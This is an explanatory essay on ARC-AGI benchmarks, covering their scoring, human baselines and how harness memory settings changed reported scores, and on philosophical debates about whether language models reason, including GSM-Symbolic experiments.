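Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could use, which makes his an explication in Carnap's sense. He didn't claim it was the "one true" definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything we mean by the word reduces to it. An old judge, for example, may learn new software slowly and still be very good at weighing evidence.

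The full formula also measures information by the length of the shortest program that can produce it, so nobody can calculate it exactly. For a language model, testers would also have to work out how much of its training data, perhaps trillions of tokens, was relevant to a given task.

### What the ARC puzzles keep

Chollet designed his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to control priors and experience instead of measuring them. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on ideas that people seem to have from birth or soon after, such as objects, simple shapes, small numbers and goals, and use no words or cultural symbols. Every puzzle has a different rule, so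 memorizing earlier puzzles shouldn't help much.

Chollet said that nobody should use such a test on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes, a condition that language models probably break. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, gives an example. The foundation gives models the puzzles as grids of digits, with instructions that mention neither ARC nor which digit stands for which colour. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think still correctly wrote in its chain of thought that 3 was green and 6 magenta, so ARC material was apparently well represented in its training data.

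Developers can also have a model generate puzzles of this type, check its own solutions and train on the correct ones, perhaps millions of times. The foundation believes something like this happened with both early versions of the test, whether or not developers intended it.

The best entry in the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles, and the best in 2024 solved 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles, which take people an average of about 300 seconds instead of 30. The winners of that year's competition scored 24% on it. By September 2026, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra had scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Those scores show great skill at such puzzles, but they can't show whether a system learns new rules quickly or has practised on a million similar ones. Chollet's formula would treat these two cases very differently.

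### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and has to find out what each action does. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The designers rejected levels that random moves could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, although some opening levels are easier than that.

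Twenty-five of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately different from the public ones, so that training on the public games helps less. Half of those 110 are for testing commercial models (the semi-private set), and half are for a competition.

Completing a level isn't enough for full marks, because the score depends on how many actions the player needed. For each level $l$ of a game,

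$$S_l = \min\left\{\left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2,\ 1.15^2\right\}$$

where $h_l$ is the human baseline and $a_l$ the number of actions the system used. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. To save money, the testers stop a run when it reaches five times the human median on a level. (As printed, the formula allows up to 132% for a level, since 1.15 squared is about 1.32, but the text of the paper puts the limit at 115%.)

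Later levels count more. In a game with $n$ levels, of which the system completes the first $k$, the score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l \cdot S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

and the total score is the average over all games. Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 20 actions each. A system completes the first two in 20 actions each and the third in 40, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 100% and 25%, and its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 0.75)/15, or 25%. The first term in the formula limits any system that completes three levels out of five to 40%, however fast it was.

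Counting actions measures one part of Chollet's definition, the amount of experience a system needs within a new task. It leaves out what the system learned before the game began. It also leaves out the time, computing power and private reasoning the system uses for each move, so a move that follows an hour of thinking still counts as one action.

### Which humans set the baseline?

The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. No single person had to complete every game.

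The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If four of ten testers finish a level, the foundation ranks those four from fewest actions to most and, to be a little lenient, uses the third. The six who failed don't affect the baseline, so a system that matches it has done better than most of the people who tried.

A score of 100% is therefore well above what an ordinary tester achieves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. Even someone who completes every level would score only roughly 60% if they matched the baseline on half the levels and needed twice as many actions on the rest.

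A benchmark designer can reasonably take the baseline from successful players to compare machines with people who worked out the game. But a score of 50% doesn't mean a machine is "half as good as a human."

### What Astra could remember

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model scored 0.50% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays by two later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%, and attributes the low scores to faults in the models. The models noticed what an action did but didn't infer a rule from it, mistook the games for Tetris or Breakout, and completed levels without understanding them. For example, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 solved the first level of one game in 37 actions while misinterpreting what clicking did, and never got past the second.

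OpenAI examined the harness instead. After each action, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A model could work out on move 10 that the blue square was a key and, unless it had written that down, have to work it out again on move 11.

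OpenAI changed both settings in its own harness. The harness kept the private reasoning and, when the history grew too long, replaced older parts with a summary, a method called compaction. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

This was a fair way to defend a model against a bad result. OpenAI identified an auxiliary assumption, that the model could remember its earlier thoughts, and showed that the score changed when that assumption held. But the published comparison changed two settings at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It also used only the public games, which the foundation considers too easy and too exposed for official scores.

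ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation later ran Astra on the semi-private games with both harnesses. The official one is now called the Standard harness, and the one with the developer's own memory features is called the Provider Adapter.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| What carries over between moves | notes that the model chooses to keep | also its private reasoning, in a form the testers can't read |
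| When the history gets too long | the oldest messages drop out (as OpenAI described it in July) | a summary replaces older parts |
| Question it answers | How do models compare with the same minimal interface? | How well does a model do with the memory its developer designed for it? |
| Astra's best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that run | $26,098 | $18,817 |

In the Provider Adapter, with reasoning effort at its maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

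The scores at each level of reasoning effort are stranger than the two headline figures:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. With no reasoning effort, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so something else, perhaps the summaries, probably explains much of the gain.

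In the Standard harness, Astra also did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with a little, possibly because a model that can't reason privately writes more of its thinking into its notes, which the harness keeps. This is a guess, but comparing the notes from the two runs could test it.

The advance draft of OpenAI's announcement probably gave a slightly lower score because it used Astra's result at maximum effort. The draft's 98.6% matches that result in the table, and the published 99.9% matches the result at high effort. OpenAI states that it reports the best score at any effort. Choosing the best of six runs inflates a score a little, but these six were so close together that it hardly matters.

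The choice of harness matters much more when people compare models. OpenAI's table put Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only the lower score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement in a few months.

### Is the model or the system being tested?

TNW concludes that an "assembled system" scored 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. This distinction seems too strict, since TNW also notes that any developer can use the same memory features through OpenAI's interface, and OpenAI uses them in ChatGPT. But the features are part of the software around the network, and a rival's model might gain as much from its own software. TNW reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

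The foundation has a good reason to distrust special harnesses. It hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, then tested them on games the researchers hadn't seen. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another game the model scored 0% with and without it. A harness like this can contain its designers' understanding of the games, in which case the score partly measures their understanding as well as the model's ability.

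This objection doesn't apply to memory. Keeping a model's earlier thoughts gives it no information about ARC-AGI-3 that it hasn't worked out itself. The human testers also remembered their thoughts between moves, and nobody considered this an unfair advantage. To get a human baseline for the Standard harness, the foundation could have a different person make each move, using only the record and their predecessors' notes. People would surely do worse under those conditions, though nobody knows by how much.

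ARC Prize counts a system as AGI if it can learn every skill that people can learn, just as efficiently. The definition doesn't require the system to work from notes. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. This additional requirement may be sensible, but a system could fail it and still meet the definition.

So 99.9% is probably the better score for comparing Astra with people, while 62.7% is the better one for comparing it with other models. In a third harness, Astra could run its own code and built tools such as a maze solver. The human testers had no such help, and the foundation rightly treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

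Perception can also differ between people and models. A person sees a coloured picture, while the official harness sends the model a grid of symbols as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that success on ARC-AGI-3 depends on perception, not planning. The foundation had ruled out perception as the limiting factor because Opus 4.6 could solve some games from the same text with the right harness. That result shows that text can be enough, but not that a model would learn as fast from text as from pictures.

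### Does a harder test refine the concept or protect the verdict?

ARC-AGI-2 succeeded ARC-AGI-1 after more than five years, and ARC-AGI-3 followed one year later. About six months after that, Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation is already considering the next benchmark. Someone who thinks AGI has arrived can object that this will go on forever, since each time a system passes, the same people will write a harder test and announce that AGI is still missing.

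ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The best models scored below 1% at the time, so the caveat came before any model was close to passing. When Astra passed, ARC Prize called it a major milestone but declined to call it AGI, because the games have a narrow format and fixed goals, unlike the real world.

This reasoning is sound if the test checks a necessary condition for AGI. By the foundation's definition, a system that can't learn simple games as efficiently as people doesn't have AGI, but a system that can learn them that efficiently may still be unable to learn many other things.

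Replacing a test is also legitimate when people have found ways to pass it without the ability it was meant to measure. Legg and Hutter make this point about randomness, and the evidence from Gemini 3 gave the foundation a reason to think this had happened with the earlier puzzles. The foundation hasn't offered comparable evidence that Astra took a shortcut on ARC-AGI-3. It is moving on because it thinks the games cover too little.

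But the order of events also creates a bias. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the test as "easy for humans, hard for AI". If designers choose tasks that current systems do badly, those systems will score badly on the test. A low score at launch then shows that a gap remains, but not how large it is. People would likewise score badly on a test made of tasks that are easy for machines and hard for humans, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers in a second.

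Whether a new test refines the concept also depends on what else its scores predict. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a benchmark should show a statistical relationship with success on real tasks. The early evidence for ARC-AGI-3 is mixed. Astra scored 55 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in the Standard harness, and it also scored much higher on some tests of office work and science. But TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on a broad index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as its predecessor. Two models are too few to show whether ARC-AGI-3 scores correlate with results on other tests.

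The foundation has made testable predictions of its own, and one of them failed. Before the launch, it expected that even when AI systems solved a game, they might need far more actions than people. It has since reported that once frontier models work out how a game functions, they generally play about as efficiently as people.

The claim that AGI does not yet exist also needs a condition that would refute it. The foundation's aim suggests that the claim would be refuted if capable designers spent an agreed period looking for tasks that ordinary people learn easily and the best system doesn't, and found none. Until someone sets the period and the rules, a sceptic can always say that designers may still find such a task.

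For its next benchmark, ARC Prize is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. But most people have never made a significant invention or improved an AI system. If ordinary people can't pass the test either, a system's failure won't show that it lacks an ability that humans have.

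## What would it mean for a language model to reason?

GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3, but the benchmark counts moves, which doesn't show how Astra chose them. People disagree about whether this result shows that Astra reasoned about the rules of the games. Some would call any system with such results a reasoner, while others want to know how it got them.

### Four meanings

*What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) gives a simple example of reasoning. You wake up and remember that it rained last night. You also know that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, so you conclude that the streets are wet and choose your shoes accordingly. If a language model receives the same two premises and generates "The streets are wet", people who say it reasoned could mean at least four things.

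People who say that a language model reasons may only mean that it reaches correct conclusions on problems that require inference. Researchers can test this claim by giving the model many new problems and counting its correct answers. A low score would be evidence against the claim.

People who say that a language model reasons may mean that it wrote text in the form of steps, such as "It rained. If it rained, the streets are wet. Therefore, the streets are wet." Anyone can check this by reading the output. In this sense, a model has reasoned even if its steps are nonsensical, but not if it prints only the right answer.

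People who say a language model reasoned to a conclusion may mean that its internal process followed the structure of the inference, so that something in the network represented each premise and the model combined these to reach the conclusion. Testing this requires access to the model's activations. If researchers altered whatever represented a premise such as "it rained" and the conclusion stayed the same, that would count against the claim.

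Or they may mean that the model drew the conclusion because it took the premises to support it. Boghossian thinks all inference requires this. Of the four meanings, this is the hardest to test.

The meanings come apart in ordinary cases:

| | Correct conclusion | Text in steps | Internal process follows the inference | Takes the premises to support the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem prover (a program that derives theorems by fixed rules) | yes | only if it prints the proof | yes | presumably not |
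| A student who copies a proof without following it | yes | yes | no | no |
| A small child who sees that one of two cups is empty and finds the toy under the other | yes | no | presumably | disputed |

### How the literature slides between them

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) collects definitions from research on language models. A survey by Huang and Chang describes reasoning as a cognitive process that uses evidence, arguments and logic, and as thinking in a logical and systematic way. Both definitions describe a process. The survey also recognizes "informal reasoning", which relies on intuition, experience and common sense, so a good hunch might also count as reasoning.

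Højer also traces how "reasoning" came to describe an output format. One influential paper claimed that chain-of-thought prompting "elicits reasoning", and developers now sell "reasoning models", which write long chains of thought before they answer. Researchers had observed that models get more answers right when they write out steps. This is evidence about the text and the answers, but calling it "reasoning" also suggests something about the process that produced them. According to Højer, even nonsensical chains of thought can improve scores on certain tasks, so the steps people read may not be what helps.

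The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) combines three of the meanings in one short passage. It says that a reasoning model applies general rules and logic, builds a chain of thought step by step, and can solve completely new problems. A model could do any one of these without the other two.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind define reasoning as the ability to draw valid conclusions and make inferences by applying logical principles. Their framework covers only what a system accomplishes, but their appendix adds a condition on how the system works: "automatic pattern matching" typically wouldn't count as reasoning. A system that reached only correct conclusions by matching patterns would therefore pass a test based on results but fail one that followed the appendix. The appendix also lists basic arithmetic as a kind of reasoning, so a pocket calculator would count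 as reasoning in that respect.

### Højer's two conditions

Højer argues that language models perform statistical inference and don't reason. He treats a model as a Markov process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. For a language model, the state is its current input text, up to some maximum length. The model's weights determine a probability distribution over next tokens for each possible text. Training makes these distributions match existing text, so it favors logic only as far as that text is logical. Højer therefore regards apparent reasoning as regularities from the data, with no guarantee of consistency.

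Two conditions express how close those regularities come to logic. The first concerns changes that preserve a problem's logic, such as rewording:

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \epsilon_T \quad \text{for every } t \in T$$

Here $T$ is the set of permitted changes, $t(x)$ is the text after one of them, and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same set of outputs. The output distribution should barely change when the wording changes but the logic doesn't. Suppose a model answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, then 82% and 18% after the question is reworded. The distance is 0.08, so the model passes if the tolerance $\epsilon_T$ is 0.1 and fails if it is 0.05.

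The second condition concerns a rule of logic $r$, for example the rule that leads from "it rained" and "if it rained, the streets are wet" to "the streets are wet":

$$\kappa_\theta(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta_r \quad \text{for every } (x, y) \in \mathcal{R}_r$$

The set $\mathcal{R}_r$ contains every pair in which the conclusion $y$ follows from the text $x$ by that rule. The model should therefore give a valid conclusion a probability near 1, falling short by at most $\delta_r$.

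Both conditions need repair before anyone can use them. If the rewording replaces Olga with Ruth, the right answer may change from "Olga" to "Ruth", and a perfect reasoner would fail the first condition with the maximum distance of 1. Testers would have to change the names back before comparing. A model that always answers "yes" passes the first condition perfectly, so passing it means little without the second. The second condition is impossible to meet when a text has several valid conclusions, so it works only for questions that have one right answer. If we add the premise "if it rained, the match is off", the same rule gives two conclusions, and they can't both have a probability of 95%.

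People would also fail the first condition for reasoning if it required complete invariance. Højer cites Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who found in 1981 that 72% of people preferred the safer of two programmes against a deadly disease when the description counted lives saved. Only 22% preferred it when the description counted deaths, although the outcomes were the same.

Højer cites experiments in which models failed on reworded problems as evidence that they don't reason. But Højer writes that a good result on the two measures would "do no more than illustrate the stability" of the model's distributions, so success wouldn't count as evidence of reasoning. The two conditions are useful for measuring consistency, but they can't test Højer's conclusion if no score would change it.

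### A theorem prover is a Markov process too

Describing a language model as a Markov process doesn't show that it can't reason, because the same description fits every computer with finite memory. Suppose a theorem prover has its premises in memory and receives no further input. Its state is the complete content of its memory, and the program determines the next state from the current one. This is a Markov process in which every probability is 0 or 1. If the program sometimes chooses its next step at random, some probabilities lie in between. A theorem prover explicitly follows rules of logic, so anyone who claims that no Markov process can reason must also accept that theorem provers can't.

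Højer offers the Markov view as an illustration, and also argues from how language models are trained. Nobody writes rules of logic into a model, and predicting text doesn't require it to respect them, so there is no guarantee that it will. But the training objective determines only what training rewards, not which procedure the network learns. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes an experiment in which a network learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clocks, where 9 plus 5 is 2). The network first memorized the examples, then developed a general method for calculating the answer, and later lost what it had memorized. Clock arithmetic is far simpler than most reasoning, so the experiment shows only that training on examples can produce a general procedure.

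Højer's description of training also fits base models better than recent ones. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1-Zero by rewarding correct final answers, whether or not they resembled existing text.

Højer suggests replacing "reasoning" with "inference", which in statistics means generalizing from a sample. This probably wouldn't make things clearer, because people would soon be arguing about whether models "really infer". Boghossian uses "inference" for reasoning with beliefs, and *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) notes that it is also a technical term for the way a language model generates text.

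### Rothschild's case for reasoning

Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, comes to the opposite conclusion, largely because he sets a different standard. He counts a system as successful at domain-general reasoning if it regularly makes reasonably good inferences in most areas that people reason about, such as causes, numbers and other people's goals, and doesn't do so by memorization or something close to it. He argues that language models are the only AI systems with substantial success at this. Theorem provers make excellent deductions but few other kinds of inference, and Go programs can't predict what a falling cup will do.

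In one example, Rothschild asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It answered that the roll would move towards the lower side and might fall off. Rothschild calls this cogent. But a roll standing on its end would probably stay where it is on such a slight slope, and the answer left this out. Even when the standard is as modest as "reasonably good", someone has to decide how to grade the answers.

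Some critics say that language models can't reason because they lack the right mental states or connections to the world. Rothschild replies that these critics use "reason" in another sense. He means only that a system draws reasonable inferences "in the mechanical sense of spitting them out". This is close to the first of the four meanings, but he also excludes memorization, which is a claim about how the system gets its answers. Correct answers therefore show reasoning in his sense only if the testers can rule out recall.

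He supports that part of his claim by arguing that there isn't enough text in the world for models to copy whole question-and-answer exchanges. That seems right for most conversations. He adds that even choosing which stored text to repeat would be a difficult inference problem. This is less convincing, since a search engine also chooses texts, and few people would say it reasons about their content.

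Rothschild says his claim that language models are the only general reasoners would be refuted if a system without any language training could continue videos in ways that require good reasoning about causes, numbers and people's goals, or learn new video games as fast as people do. He wrote in 2025 that no AI system could learn new games that fast. Astra has since done so with the simple games of ARC-AGI-3, but Astra is a language model, so its success fits his main claim. Success by a system without language training would not refute the claim that language models are general reasoners. To refute that, someone would have to show that their inferences are poor in many areas, or that their good answers come from recall.

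### Block's machine

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that no amount of good behaviour is enough to make a machine intelligent. He imagined programmers listing every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side replies sensibly. Their machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with the exchange so far, and prints the next line. It would respond sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking.

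Block compared it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and uses each one's moves against the other. The man seems brilliant until we learn his method. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it, but he didn't require that process to be human. He would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but processed information very differently. So on his view, showing that a language model works differently from a brain doesn't show that it can't reason.

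The obvious reply is that no such machine could exist. Block estimated that it would need about $10^{1500}$ conversations. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point with a much smaller example. For 100-word conversations with a 10,000-word vocabulary, a table with one response per conversation needs $10^{400}$ entries, while the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms.

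Block answered that the machine only had to be logically possible. That is enough to refute a definition, because if "reasoning" simply meant giving sensible answers, a logically possible machine that gave them without reasoning would be a counterexample. But most people who point to a model's answers are offering evidence about a real system, not a definition, so it matters that a complete table is physically impossible.

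Højer's description of a language model also amounts to such a table, with one row for every possible input. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and inputs 100,000 tokens long would give $10^{500{,}000}$ rows. Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion weights, so it can't store a table nearly that large and has to compute the rows as required.

This rules out a complete table, but not a model that combines many stored fragments with shallow rules of thumb. Such a model could do well on familiar kinds of problems and fail on unusual ones. Sceptics today usually have something like this in mind. Only testing the model on suitably chosen problems, or examining its internals, can show whether they are right.

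### What would evidence from inside look like?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, lists four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must be able to use the information, and using it must enable behaviour that still works when the situation changes slightly. The state must also help cause the behaviour. Researchers can test this by altering the state. Suppose a model solves a seating puzzle, and a pattern in its activations seems to stand for "Olga is in seat 3". If the pattern does represent her seat, changing it to the one for seat 5 should make the model name different neighbours for Olga. If the model's answers turn into nonsense instead, the pattern probably didn't represent her seat.

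Yetman argues that representations drive at least some of what language models do, but leaves open whether this amounts to thought or understanding. Representation alone isn't reasoning, since a map of Toronto represents streets without reasoning about them. To support the claim that a model reasons, researchers would also have to show that its representations combine in the right way. For example, changing the model's internal representation of "it rained" to "it didn't rain" should change its conclusion that the streets are wet, but not an unrelated conclusion about train times.

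Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue in *Inferential Transitions* that the core of inference is a transition between sentence-like mental representations that follows a rule built into the system. The rule may be a bad one. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that a teacher who marks a student's inference as wrong still regards it as an inference. So a silly mistake doesn't show that a model isn't reasoning.

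According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, as Gottlieb and colleagues quote them, a mind can have a rule built in even if errors prevent it from following the rule most of the time. A low score alone therefore can't refute the claim that a model has the rule. Anyone who defends a model this way needs to name the source of the errors and predict that the score will rise when that source is removed.

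### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian's taking condition says that a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that (2014 print version, quoted in McHugh and Way 2016, *Against the Taking Condition*). A process with the right structure is not enough to meet it. The condition is meant to distinguish inferring, which a person does, from one belief merely causing another. For example, if the word "rain" makes you think of your grandmother, you haven't inferred anything about her.

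McHugh and Way reject the condition. Small children seem to reason, but they may lack the concept of one thing supporting another. It is also hard to say what the taking does. Suppose it adds a third premise to the rain example, "these two premises support the conclusion that the streets are wet". The thinker then has to take all three premises to support the conclusion, which adds a fourth, and so on forever. Lewis Carroll described a regress of this kind in 1895.

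Wright (2012) also thinks philosophers should drop the taking condition, and Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that we don't need it to understand inference. In a later paper, Boghossian himself grants that quick inferences such as the one about rain seem to involve no separate state of taking. If so, it would be unreasonable to deny that language models reason merely because nobody has found such a state in them.

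Researchers could still try to test whether a model takes its premises to support its conclusion. Someone who takes a horoscope to support the conclusion that they'll pass an exam should give up that conclusion, or look for other grounds, once they decide that horoscopes are worthless. Researchers could likewise persuade a model that its premises don't support its conclusion and see whether it withdraws the conclusion. But McHugh and Way distinguish taking premises to support a conclusion from merely treating them as support. A person who walks across a bridge treats it as safe, often without thinking about whether it is. A model that withdraws its conclusion may only be treating the premises as support, and it's unclear what behaviour could show that it does more.

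Gottlieb and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on the taking condition. They argue that only non-rational interventions can change associations. For example, arguments won't stop someone from thinking of pepper when they hear "salt", but good evidence can change a conclusion about whether a shop is open. They claim that a language model's transitions change only in the ways that associations do, and conclude that such models merely associate, if they think at all.

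The result depends on what counts as changing a transition. Retraining a model through thousands of small adjustments resembles conditioning. But if a user writes that the water on the street came from a sprinkler, a model may immediately withdraw its conclusion that it rained, which looks like a response to a reason. Someone who agrees with Gottlieb and colleagues could say that the message only started a different transition, since the weights stayed the same. They would then have to explain why the same isn't true of a person who hears about the sprinkler.

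According to Gottlieb and colleagues, the philosopher Cameron Buckner treats inference as a refined form of association. For instance, some lions have learned that a giraffe is safe to attack when it is stuck in a sandy riverbed. On Buckner's view, a lioness who recognizes a new situation as one of this kind makes an inference. If he is right, a purely associative language model might also reason.

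### Form without meaning

The linguist Emily Bender and her co-author Alexander Koller raised a different objection in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language, mainly what speakers intend to communicate. They argue that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning, because its training data contains only the forms. In their thought experiment, a clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages and begins to answer in place of one islander. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander asks how to use some sticks to fight off a bear, it can't help because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

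Bender and Koller did make a testable claim. They noted that GPT-2 couldn't reliably complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that no model trained purely on text could. But in May 2020, shortly before their paper appeared, OpenAI had reported that GPT-3, also trained purely on text, got two-digit additions right 100% of the time after seeing some examples in its prompt. Supporters of the objection can reply that a model may print "eight" without knowing what eight is, but then they accept that correct sums don't require meaning and have to name something else that does.

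People who object that text-only models lack meaning could predict, for example, that such a model will fail if someone invents an arrangement of ropes and pulleys, describes it in words and asks which weight will rise. Other people could build the arrangement and check the answer. Success on many newly invented arrangements would count against the objection. If its supporters would accept no such result, because by "meaning" they mean contact with the world itself, then their claim is true by definition and implies nothing about what the models can do. The claim also wouldn't apply directly to the many current models trained on images and sound as well as text.

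Other theories of meaning make different observations relevant. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) discusses the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that the meaning of an expression lies in its role in inferences. Part of understanding "I have twenty dollars" is knowing that you can infer "I can buy a paperback that costs twenty dollars" from it. On this view, if a model reliably drew such conclusions, that would be evidence that it had grasped some meaning.

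Even if Bender and Koller are right about meaning, language models might still be able to reason. If all blicks are dorps and Kim is a blick, then Kim is a dorp, and you can work this out without knowing what a blick is. Theorem provers work entirely this way. The objection is stronger for everyday conclusions, such as inferring that the streets are wet because it is raining when no stated premise connects the two, because these depend on what the words refer to.

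## Which experiments can tell reasoning from recall?

A model that completes the rain example with "The streets are wet" may have combined the two premises, or it may have reproduced a sentence that often follows a mention of rain in its training data. The answer is the same either way, so to find out which happened, researchers have to change something and see how that affects the answer. They can alter the problem, make it longer, choose one that nobody has solved, or interfere with the model while it runs.

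A model may recall an answer because the question and its solution were in the training data. Or it may recall a method because the data contained many similar problems, and apply the familiar steps to new numbers. Most people solve quadratic equations the second way, and few of us would deny that they reason. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter standard. It defines logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal, which excludes imitating steps seen before. An experiment can therefore rule out recalled answers without settling whether applying a recalled method counts as reasoning.

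### The same problem with other numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems, and turned them into templates with slots for names and numbers. They filled each template 50 times, which gave 5,000 new problems. A model that had only memorized the published answers would get nearly all of the new problems wrong.

The main results were less dramatic. Most of the 25 models did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the originals, and for some, including GPT-4o, the drop was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Scores also varied between the 50 sets, by more than 12 percentage points for the small model Gemma2-9B.

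Mirzadeh and colleagues regard this variation as a sign of fragile reasoning, but it provides little evidence beyond the average score. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each problem, its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 problems would typically differ by about 18 points through luck alone. The expected gap is smaller if some problems are much harder than others.

The best-known experiment in "GSM-Symbolic" took math word problems and added a clause that looks relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such clauses cut accuracy by up to 65%, and showing a model eight worked versions of the same problem without the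 clause mostly didn't help.

This is evidence against the claim that those models reliably reach correct conclusions, which is the first of the four meanings of reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues also conclude that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. Wrong answers alone can't establish that claim about the process, since a model could also produce them by reasoning badly.

### How many answers changed?

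Suppose we give a model 100 pairs of problems. The second problem in each pair is the first one plus an irrelevant clause, so the right answer stays the same.

| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 78 | 12 |
| Original wrong | 4 | 6 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 82%. But the drop of 8 points hides some of the changes, because four answers went from wrong to right. If the model also gave two different wrong answers in two of the six remaining pairs, the share of changed answers is

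$$\frac{12 + 4 + 2}{100} = 18\%$$

Some of these answers would have changed anyway, because a model samples its output. To measure how many, we ask the original questions again. If seven answers change, the clause accounts for roughly 11 of the 18 points.

Even the drop in accuracy might be luck. In 16 pairs, only one answer was right, and in 12 of those the wrong answer was to the altered version. If the clause made no difference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 8% of the time. Many researchers would not call that statistically significant, so 100 pairs are too few to detect a drop of this size reliably.

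We also need to know how the same clauses affect people's accuracy. Each person should get only one version of each problem, because someone who sees both will notice the difference. If people's accuracy falls from 88% to 81%, the model's drop doesn't show that it lacks something people have. If theirs falls only from 88% to 87%, the clauses affect the model in a way that they don't affect people.

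Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a grade-school student with real understanding wouldn't vary so much when only the names change, but their main experiments included no students, and real students can behave unexpectedly. In a French study from around 1980, 97 primary-school pupils were told that a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked for the captain's age, and 76 of them calculated one from the numbers. They had probably learned that every number in a school problem is there for a reason, and a model trained on school problems may have picked up the same habit. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) separates errors that models share with people from errors that people typically avoid.

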